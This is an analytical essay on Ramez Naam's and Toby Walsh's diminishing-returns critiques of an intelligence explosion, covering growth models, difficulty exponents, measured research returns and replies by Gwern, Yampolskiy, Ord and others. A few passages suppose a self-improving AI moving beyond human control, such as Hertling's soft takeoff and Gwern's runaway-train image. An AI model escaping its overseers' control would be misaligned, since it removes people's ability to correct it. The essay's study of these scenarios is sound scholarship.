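# Ramez Naam's and Toby Walsh's diminishing-returns arguments against an intelligence explosion

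## The intelligence explosion and the two critiques of it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines able to design better machines keep doing so until they far surpass human intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. People often call it the technological singularity, though that term also has other meanings. Two critics of the idea are Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction novelist, and Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales. Unlike critics who doubt that a machine could ever think, both accept that machines can become more intelligent than people. But they deny that this would set off runaway growth, largely because each improvement may require more effort or yield a smaller gain than the one before.

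### Good's argument and Vinge's addition

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Walsh's quotation of the passage leaves out this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

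The weak point in Good's argument is the step from "better" to "explosion". His premises imply that each new machine is better than the last, but not how much better it is or how long it takes to design. Improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little, if each is small enough compared with the one before.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that intelligence greater than ours would speed up progress, and saw "no reason" why this progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Good's argument requires only that each generation of machines improve on the last, whereas Vinge also expected each generation to take less time. He argued by analogy that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they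 can test possibilities in their heads, and that machines running such simulations faster still would outpace people in the same way. The analogy includes no estimate of how hard it is to design a mind, and Naam's critique starts from that omission. Vinge nevertheless gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

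Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and each generation takes a year to produce the next. If each generation adds the same amount of intelligence, it runs 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear growth. If each generation doubles intelligence, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth.

If each generation doubles intelligence and also takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next six months, and the next three months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. At the end of each generation, intelligence is 2/(2 − t) times its starting level, where t is the number of years since the start, and this grows without limit as t approaches 2. Vinge's shrinking time scale produces this kind of growth if the gains per generation do not shrink.

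In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave 2^t as his example of exponential growth and 1/(1 − t) as his example of hyperbolic growth. The second is the curve just described, with time measured in units of two years.

| Time t | Linear, 1 + t | Exponential, 2^t | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
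| 1 | 2 | 2 | no finite value |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

The curves differ in how the growth rate depends on the level of intelligence already reached. Doubling the intelligence doubles the growth rate on the exponential curve and quadruples it on the hyperbolic curve.

Walsh draws two "mathematical quibbles" from this. First, the technological singularity need not be a singularity in the mathematical sense. The function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1, where its slope is no longer finite. But many proponents argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential function such as 2^t has no singularity because its slope is always finite. Second, when measured on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, and the explosion becomes a straight line.

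Walsh assumes that intelligence can be measured and that a singularity means exponential growth on an "appropriate and reasonable scale", but he does not try to settle which scale is right. This is a gap in both his position and his opponents', because neither asserting nor denying exponential growth has a definite meaning until someone fixes the scale. Hyperbolic growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. For example, 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1, and so does its logarithm.

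### What each author denies and what each grants

Walsh describes the singularity as the point at which people build a machine that can redesign itself, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and quickly exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He calls this improbable and gives six arguments: the "fast thinking dog", "anthropocentric", "meta-intelligence", "diminishing returns", "limits of intelligence" and "computational complexity" arguments.

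Naam argues against a narrower claim, the "hard takeoff", in which Vinge's time scale keeps shrinking until machines design their successors in less than a microsecond. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he judges this "almost certainly wrong". His favourite counterexample is the chip maker Intel, which he treats as a superhuman intelligence made of tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores. Intel uses its processors to design better processors. This loop helped to drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but Naam doesn't count it as a takeoff because the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

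A commenter under SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) objected that the example contradicts the argument, since Intel's collective intelligence, people and processors together, is growing exponentially. Against Naam's own definition the objection fails, because he denies shrinking doubling times and Intel's did not shrink. Against Walsh's definition it would succeed. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty. Walsh would have to call that a singularity if it carried machines far past people, and Naam could call it Moore's law. (Naam's model of rising difficulty, in which each design step gains less than the last, would rule out steady doubling too, so his arithmetic commits him to more than his example does.)

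The term "singularity" is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) disputed this, arguing that AI neither improved itself repeatedly nor exceeded human intelligence. AI could do both and still improve too slowly to meet Walsh's definition, let alone Naam's.

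Both critics concede a great deal. In 2016, Walsh predicted that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, roughly 2046 to 2056, and said many colleagues agreed. He thought people "might just have to program much of this painfully" themselves. He expected that the effects on the economy and society might be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists supposed, but still large for work and war.

Naam gave no date for such minds but held that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy rules them out. He thought the same of "uploading", the copying of a brain's wiring into a computer. He expected a supercomputer able to simulate a whole human brain at full speed to be on the market by about 2035 to 2040. Uploading would still face two obstacles. A scan fine enough to map the wiring destroys the brain, and nobody knows how much detail a working copy needs. Naam thought the arrival of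 digital minds would be "a big deal" but not a singularity.

### The texts and their versions

Naam made his case in two guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog in February 2014. He set out the general argument in "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", then added the mathematics in a sequel, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye". He later put an updated version of the first post on his own site. Readers usually date the update to 2015, though the page carries no date. In the original, which Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, Naam's worked example ends with an AI that can only design a less intelligent successor. In the update, the successor is more intelligent, but the gains then shrink.

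Walsh presented *The Singularity May Never Be Near* at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in February 2016, and the association's journal, *AI Magazine*, published a slightly revised version in 2017. The revision keeps all six arguments but drops a sentence claiming that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities.

### The claim that nobody has a reason to build strong AI

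Naam also made an argument about timing that does not depend on any growth curve. He wrote that very little work on "strong AI" was under way because nobody had an incentive to do it. He doubted that anyone would want a self-driving car with its own opinions, which might ask for a raise or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. In his view, sentience brings no advantage to software companies, and the research could absorb money for decades. He added that nobody knew how to build a sentient machine, and that success would raise questions no investor wants to face, such as whether switching the machine off is murder.

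Naam's argument shifts from intelligence to sentience. Good's chain needs a machine that can design machines well, whether or not it is sentient. Naam expected "lots of demand" for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people, all without sentience. That demand is an incentive to build the general ability that the explosion requires.

The novelist William Hertling replied within weeks. "There's no lack of incentive," he wrote, pointing to the billions of dollars going into brain projects and AI companies, and to lonely elderly people who might want a companion. A car that finds a faster route or avoids an accident already needs goals and initiative, which he thought came close to having opinions. He also argued that ethical problems had not stopped anyone from building nuclear bombs. Later investment supports his point about incentive. Walsh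 (2025) reports in *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* that by February 2025 companies were investing nearly US$1 billion a day in AI, about a quarter of the world's research and development budget.

Hertling agreed with Naam on the hard takeoff and added another reason: testing takes time. An AI that fills 10,000 computers might try 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea needs ten hours of training and two of testing, one round takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. This assumes there is no room to run tests in parallel. With a hundred clusters of that size, the same round would take five days.

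Hertling instead forecast a "soft takeoff" that doesn't require machines to design better machines. If Moore's law continued, an AI that needed 10,000 computers would need 100 ten years later and only one ten years after that, so a single AI would become a population of fast ones within two decades. He thought the result would be unknowable and probably beyond human control, and he was willing to call that a singularity.

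### Dvorsky, Alexander and the argument over words

The futurist George Dvorsky challenged Naam to a debate in 2014, after an article in *Popular Science* called Naam a "Singularity skeptic". In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam defined a singularity as "a divide-by-zero moment", when a value jumps from a finite number to infinity. He said that being twice as smart as a human does not mean you can make yourself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that no one claims a jump to infinity. He said the worry is that intelligence could rise very high fairly quickly, which would require neither sentience nor humanlike reasoning. Naam replied that people should then stop using the word "singularity", and Dvorsky agreed to retire it.

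Dvorsky's answer weakens the definition, since ruling out an infinite rise doesn't rule out a large, fast, finite one. To argue against a finite rise, Naam had to return to the argument from difficulty. He cited a class of computing problems in which exponentially more computing power produces roughly linear progress, and drug development, where progress has slowed even as computers improved. Dvorsky was "still on the fence" about a fast takeoff, and argued that a machine could do great harm without one. By the end, they were discussing how to make societies resilient to new technology and had little left to dispute about growth.

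Naam's exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was about expert opinion on AI risk. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Naam quoted the AI researchers Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who all dismissed the danger, and repeated the example of the opinionated car. He noted that he had managed AI researchers but was not one. Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, called the selection cherry-picked and offered a counter-list that included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He also argued that the camps differed less than the lists suggested. According to the summary of his post in Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), both camps wanted a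 few bright people working on the problem, without panic or a ban.

Little of this bears on runaway growth. Marcus Hutter, who is on Alexander's own list, expected an explosion in the speed of computation but "not necessarily" one in intelligence. Alexander also cited a 2014 survey in which researchers put even odds on human-level AI by 2040, and 75% expected superintelligence within thirty years after that. A hard takeoff would take far less than thirty years, so a respondent could share that majority view and still agree with Naam about the hard takeoff.

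### Walsh's later views

Walsh returned to the subject in his 2018 book *2062*, named for the year by which he imagined machines overtaking people. In the extract on Scroll.in, he is more cautious about dates than in 2016, putting machines that match humans at least half a century away. He also makes a weaker claim about the singularity. In the paper he called it improbable, but in the book he disputes only that it is inevitable, which is compatible with an explosion being quite likely. As part of his evidence, he stated flatly that nobody had ever built a computer system that could recursively self-improve.

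Walsh's emphasis had shifted by February 2025, when he wrote in an essay that it would be "conceited" to think that computers, once they matched human intelligence, would not surpass it. He welcomed the "imminent arrival of smarter artificial intelligence" and was calm about it because, he argued, intelligence brings wisdom and humility, humanity's collective intelligence already far exceeds any individual's, and competition keeps such powers in check. None of these is a reason to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow. At the Sydney Writers' Festival that year, he called AI "perhaps the next step in our evolution" and expected disruption on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but much faster, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*. Blair (2026) reported in *Top AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for Future Challenges* that Walsh told Australia's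 National Press Club in February 2026 that the country was ill-prepared for artificial general intelligence.

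## Naam's model of rising difficulty

Naam's case against a hard takeoff depends on how fast the effort of designing a mind rises with the intelligence of that mind. The argument has four steps:

1. In a hard takeoff, each AI designs a more intelligent successor in less time than its own makers needed.
2. In most interesting problems, the effort rises faster than the size of the problem.
3. Designing a more intelligent mind is probably a problem of this kind.
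4. So each AI improves on its maker by a smaller proportion than its maker did, the gains add up to a finite total, and there is no takeoff.

Naam supports the second step with computational chemistry. Chemists began simulating molecules on computers in the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, yet problems such as protein folding and drug behaviour were still hard when he wrote. An exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is impractical for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. According to Naam, even the fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to N^2, where N is the size of the system, so doubling the size quadruples the work.

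The third step is an analogy. In chemistry, N is the size of a physical system, and the running time can be worked out from a known algorithm. Nobody has such an algorithm for designing minds, and "twice as intelligent" has no meaning as obvious as that of "twice as many atoms". Naam himself presented the step as an analogy, writing "by analogy, if designing intelligence is an N^2 problem". In his second post he called non-linear difficulty "very likely" but left open whether it was quadratic, cubic or exponential.

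### The 70% error

In the original 2014 post, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it. He wrote that if the difficulty is quadratic, this AI would fall short of "escape velocity" because it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Naam's figure of 0.71 times the intelligence cannot be right, because an AI more capable than its designers should be able to do at least as well as they did. Gwern adds that it could simply copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. Naam had divided by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying by it. When difficulty is quadratic, twice the design ability yields about 1.41 times the intelligence.

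In the updated post's corrected model, the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, and that successor achieves a further 19% gain. The chain of successors never ends, but the gains keep shrinking, so the total levels off at double the intelligence of the first AI.

### A formula for the corrected figures

The formula below is a reconstruction from Naam's figures. Let the human team have an intelligence of 1, and suppose that a mind of intelligence I takes an effort of I^p to design, where p is the difficulty exponent. The team builds an AI of intelligence 2, which takes an effort of 2^p. In the same time, an AI of intelligence I(n) can put in I(n) times as much effort as the team did. Its successor therefore satisfies I(n+1)^p = 2^p × I(n), or

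I(n+1) = 2 × I(n)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this gives 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. The step from 2 to 2.83 is Naam's 40% gain (more exactly 41%), the next step is his 19% gain, and the limit of 4 is double the first AI's intelligence. In general, the chain levels off at an intelligence of 2^(p/(p−1)), where a mind can only design its equal.

| Difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence I | First five values | Ceiling |
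|---|---|---|
| I (p = 1) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| I^1.1 | 1, 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| I^1.5 | 1, 2, 3.17, 4.32, 5.31 | 8 |
| I^2 | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| I^3 | 1, 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |
| e^I (exponential) | 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam's second post included a chart of such curves by Paul Baumbart, a reader of his blog. The caption defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. At least within the model, this definition settles the question of scale that Walsh left open, because a mind is twice as intelligent if it does twice the research in the same time. Naam reported that almost every non-linear assumption led to convergence. The lowest curve was for exponential difficulty. He thought this quite likely for minds because many real problems, such as simulating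 quantum systems or finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are exponentially difficult.

But a ceiling need not be low. At p = 1.1, the chain passes 1,000 in the 25th generation and is still rising. Naam partly allows for this when he says there is no takeoff unless difficulty rises linearly "or very close to linearly". However, the unit is the intelligence of the whole team, so if the team has thousands of members, even at p = 2 an AI at the ceiling does the research of four such teams.

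The table also shows that the labels "polynomial" and "exponential" mean little over a short range. Exponential difficulty has a higher ceiling than cubic difficulty because e^I permanently overtakes I^3 only when I is above 4.5, and neither chain gets that far.

If difficulty rises linearly (p = 1), intelligence doubles every generation, but the generations don't get shorter, so even this case isn't a hard takeoff by Naam's definition.

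### More resources and accumulated work

In the formula, every generation has the same time and the same hardware. Naam says Baumbart's curves do include hardware that the AI designs for itself, but not the general progress of Moore's law. Gwern objects that this only makes sense for an AI confined to one computer. He points out that the same relationship can also be read as saying that each doubling of intelligence takes a steeply rising amount of computation, and an AI that can get more computation can keep improving.

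In the reconstructed formula, giving every generation k times the resources raises the ceiling from 4 to 4k at p = 2, and from 8 to 8k^2 at p = 1.5. A thousandfold increase in hardware would raise the ceiling at p = 2 to 4,000. If resources instead double with each generation, there is no ceiling, and intelligence at p = 2 eventually doubles each generation as well.

Copying is one way to add resources. Hertling used chess as an example, guessing that there were hundreds or perhaps a few thousand very strong human players, whereas the best chess program could run on millions of computers. The same could happen with AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, a leading company's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers,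 if running costs stay near today's. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Copies would duplicate some of each other's work, so progress would not rise in proportion to their number, but Naam's model leaves out the increase in researchers altogether.

Gwern also objects to "escape velocity". He argues that neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to grow without limit, and that a runaway train can escape its operators' control without reaching the speed of light, so what matters is where the process stops. He compares this with the evolution of brains, in which extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and are surely not 113 times as intelligent on any natural scale, yet the difference was enough for humans to remake the planet. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a limit on intelligence that little will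 change, but it has less force against Naam's narrower claim about speed.

A further assumption is easier to miss. In the formula, every generation starts from scratch. An AI of intelligence 3.67 spends nearly all its effort redoing work that its predecessors have already done, and this is what produces the ceiling. Suppose instead that the work accumulates, so that reaching intelligence I takes a total effort of I^p, counted from the beginning. An AI adds effort at a rate equal to its intelligence, so the total grows at the rate I, and by the chain rule p × I^(p−1) × dI/dt = I. Hence

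dI/dt = I^(2−p)/p.

Now there is no ceiling for any p. If intelligence I starts at 1 and time t is measured in units of how long the team would need to build its own equal, quadratic difficulty (p = 2) gives I = 1 + t/2, which is linear growth. Growth is quadratic at p = 1.5, exponential at p = 1, and hyperbolic below 1. If difficulty rises exponentially, intelligence still grows without limit, but only roughly as the logarithm of time.

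Real AI development lies somewhere between the two versions. A company may train a new model from scratch, but it keeps the code, data and methods from earlier work. The economic models of AI progress treat research as cumulative, which seems the better approximation. Under that assumption, intelligence in Naam's quadratic example grows linearly without limit instead of converging. His main conclusion still holds, because linear growth is not a takeoff either, and the dividing line remains p = 1.

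### How short a generation can get

Hyperbolic growth in the cumulative version depends on treating improvement as continuous, with every small gain going straight back into research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers improvement that comes in rounds instead. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so intelligence cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the gains. For example, Naam's formula with p = 0.5 gives 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and so on, which grows far faster than exponentially, but every value is finite.

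Ord proves that intelligence can grow to infinity in finite time only if it rises without bound from round to round and the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Times that halve with each round have a finite sum, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The size of each gain hardly matters. If the nth round takes a time of 1/n, there is no singularity even when an AI of capability A multiplies that capability by 2^A in each round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even when each round adds only 1/n to the capability.

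Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Hertling made the same point earlier, estimating that one round of testing would take 1.4 years. Training also adds delay. Chan and colleagues say current training runs can take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from the start. Ord guesses that growth would speed up while generations were getting shorter, settle into fast exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and later level off.

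This is a stronger reason than Naam's own for rejecting a takeoff in which machines design successors in microseconds, because it holds for any value of p. It provides little reassurance about slower scenarios. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year.

### Measured returns to research

Naam had no data on p. Economists have since estimated a closely related quantity, the research return r, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort rises as I^p, doubling the effort yields 1/p doublings of intelligence, so r = 1/p. Naam's quadratic example corresponds to r = 0.5. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, holds steady if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1, provided that nothing else limits it.

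(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. In the cumulative version of Naam's model, that exponent is 2 − p. A research return of 2 means p = 0.5 and an exponent of 1.5 in Ord's equation. The two quantities coincide only at 1, which is the threshold for both.)

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the research return for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They used a model from the economist Charles Jones in which research effort drives progress, but new ideas may become harder to find. For the chess engine Stockfish, they had 255 measurements of efficiency and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran per day. For each of the other four, they had only one figure for the overall rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. With so little data, they used Bayesian inference,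 which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it.

| Software | Research return r | Uncertainty | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.6 |
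| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.3 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The estimate for Stockfish, which is based on by far the most data, is a little more than one standard error below 1. Naam's 0.5 is within the intervals for linear programming and reinforcement learning but looks too pessimistic for the rest. For the productivity of the whole US economy, however, Erdil and colleagues estimate about 0.25, which implies a difficulty exponent of 4.

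These estimates are sensitive to method. Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth rate of its testing gives 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate. Counting authors also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments, and if that growth caused some of the progress, the true return to research effort as a whole is lower. The estimates also measure efficiency, meaning how much computation a program needs for a given result. Ord points out that a model built on efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Naam's argument was about intelligence, which could well be harder to increase.

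Later work leans towards values of r at or above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times faster within about 1.5 years. However, Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone would not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computation as the largest models grow, and nobody knows whether they do.

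Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the return at about 1, almost exactly at the threshold. They reason that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort going into them have both roughly tripled each year. The result is sensitive to the efficiency estimate. The annual efficiency gains they list range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If effort still tripled each year, these would give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

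They also cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) for the related finding that, with a fixed amount of research labour, software progress does not build on itself fast enough to accelerate. This is compatible with r above 1, because AI could still cause acceleration by adding to that labour. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026) widens the model to several linked loops, including one in which AI raises economic output and the output pays for more computers. The threshold is again 1, but it applies to the combined strength of the loops, so acceleration is possible even if r for software alone is below 1.

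Naam assumes that an AI with twice the intelligence does twice the research. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this relationship. They calculate that, with a research return of 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, to raise research productivity by 15%. The leading models of the AI company Anthropic gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers there reported that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the true gain lower, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. On these numbers, AI research remains below the threshold less because of the rising difficulty Naam described than because each improvement in AI has so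 far added so little to research.

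## Walsh's case that improvement runs into bounds

Naam derived shrinking gains from the difficulty exponent. Walsh argues more generally that improvement may run into a bound. His "diminishing returns" argument is that the gains may add up to a finite total. His "limits of intelligence" argument is that intelligence may have a ceiling, and his "computational complexity" argument is that some problems may stay out of reach however capable the machine becomes.

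### Gains that halve and gains that shrink more slowly

According to Walsh, people who expect a singularity typically assume that each generation is better than the last by a constant fraction. He says that progress with most AI systems has instead been easy at first and very difficult later, and that this helps explain why early AI researchers were so overoptimistic. A system could therefore improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed bound. In his example, each improvement is half the size of the one before, so the system "will never get beyond doubling its overall intelligence".

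That figure follows if intelligence starts at 1 and the first improvement adds 1/2. The total is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2, because every step closes half of the remaining gap. Walsh doesn't state the size of the first improvement, but the result depends on it. If the first improvement adds d, the ceiling is 1 + 2d, so a first improvement of 10 gives a ceiling of 21. The ceiling also depends on how fast the gains shrink. With a first gain of 1/2, it is 6 if each gain is 90% of the last, and 51 if each is 99% of the last. The example proves that endless improvement can be bounded, but the bound could be almost any size.

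In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without bound. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms shrink towards zero while the total grows past any number. The sum 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so are the sums of the next four terms and of the next eight, so each doubling of the number of terms adds at least another half to the total.

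The total grows very slowly, passing 10 only at the 12,367th term and 20 only at the 272,400,600th. A machine that made one such improvement a day would need about 34 years to become ten times as intelligent as it was at the start.

| Generation | Each gain half the last | nth term is 1/n | Each generation 10% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 | 2.36 |
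| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 | 12,528 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 | about 2 × 10^41 |
| 12,367 | just under 2 | 10.00 | about 10^512 |

Harmonic gains would produce an explosion only if the generations also shortened fast enough, as in Ord's result. Yampolskiy adds that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as the system improves, so it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish. He gives no evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely, and in 2015 he had written that diminishing returns set in quickly. Neither series shows what real AI research will do, and the measured research returns are too close to the threshold to resolve the question.

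### The complexity brake and the chess ratings

Returns may also diminish because the subject gets harder. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake". As scientists understand natural systems more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, which slows them down. Allen and Greaves expected the brake to slow progress in understanding cognition. Walsh infers that even exponentially improving AI might gain little intelligence if the problems it must solve get harder even faster. He says some people see such a brake in theoretical physics.

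Part of the slowdown comes from human limits, since a person needs years to learn one speciality. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that AI models can already memorise large parts of the internet and that copies of a model can share what they learn. Both abilities would reduce the slowdown, but less so in research that depends on experiments, because weather, organisms and economies run in real time and nobody can simulate them precisely enough to avoid waiting for results.

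In a 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the computer scientist Edward Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially over that time, yet the ratings rose in almost a straight line. He argued that if designing machines is like chess, there will be no explosion. If the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to its logarithm, intelligence at time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this kind of diminishing return "very plausible" for machine design but wrote that "we can't know for sure".

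His conclusion depends heavily on the scale. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, and every additional 400 points multiplies that player's odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every eight years. The same results form a straight line when plotted as ratings, as Felten does, and an exponential curve when plotted as odds. Walsh's own quibble about logarithmic scales applies here, and it counts against using chess as evidence for his side.

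A rating scale can't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. An explosion depends on how much an improved machine speeds up the next improvement, and a chess program that gains 100 points doesn't become any better at writing chess programs. Felten's data show the gains people got from exponentially growing inputs, without that feedback. They also show that the programs surpassed every human player despite diminishing returns in Elo.

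### Physical limits and Dunbar's number

Walsh points out that any thinking machine must obey the laws of physics. Nothing can travel faster than light, and nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly or predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Genewein and colleagues add other limits, including the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information and the maximum information that a finite space can hold.

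Limits of this kind rule out infinite intelligence, but they say little about the range just above ours. Walsh himself grants that they are likely to be much higher for electronic or quantum machines than the biological and chemical limits of the brain. Signals in the fastest human nerves travel at about 120 metres per second, for example, and light is about 2.5 million times faster. (Speed isn't intelligence, as Walsh argues elsewhere in the paper.)

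He also suggests that intelligence, like other complex phenomena, may have limits that don't follow directly from any law of physics. He draws an analogy to Dunbar's number, the estimated limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. Primate species with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and extending this pattern to humans gives a limit of between 100 and 250 relationships.

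The analogy is weaker than it looks. Dunbar's number is a limit for a brain of a given size, and the correlation behind it implies that a larger brain could handle a larger group. If intelligence were limited in the same way, the limit would rise with the hardware. Checkers, which Yampolskiy used in his earlier work, is a better example of a ceiling. Researchers have solved the game, so a perfect program exists and no amount of extra intelligence can beat it. But that ceiling applies to one task, and designing AI systems has no known perfect solution.

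Yampolskiy's main reply is that the limits may be so far away that an intelligence explosion would happen without reaching them. Walsh comes close to conceding this when he writes that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is at or near the limit, but "equally, there's little reason" why the limit must be far beyond us. He is admitting that nothing shows where the limit is, and that can't support his conclusion that a singularity is improbable. A limit of twice human intelligence would prevent one, but a limit of a million times human intelligence would allow about twenty doublings first.

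Genewein and colleagues are a little more definite. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted, but they treat the strength of diminishing returns as an open question. They also warn that it is hard to predict from the known limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as curing ageing.

### Hard problems

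Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. Suppose a travelling salesman wants the shortest route through n cities. For the hardest arrangement of cities, the best exact methods take roughly 2^n steps. Each extra city doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities. If the work grows faster than exponentially, then even if computing power doubles every year, the size of the problem it can solve increases by less and less.

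Some problems are undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

Walsh concludes that complexity will fundamentally limit machines built on traditional models of computation. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which find good answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately".

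Yampolskiy answers that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. He also says that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits. This is too hopeful, because quantum computers can't decide undecidable problems, and nobody knows how to make them solve the traveling salesman problem quickly.

In a fuller reply, Gwern says the argument would make AI unimportant only if most real tasks were hard in the formal sense, the best agent could then solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and slightly larger problems brought only slightly larger rewards. He disputes each of these claims.

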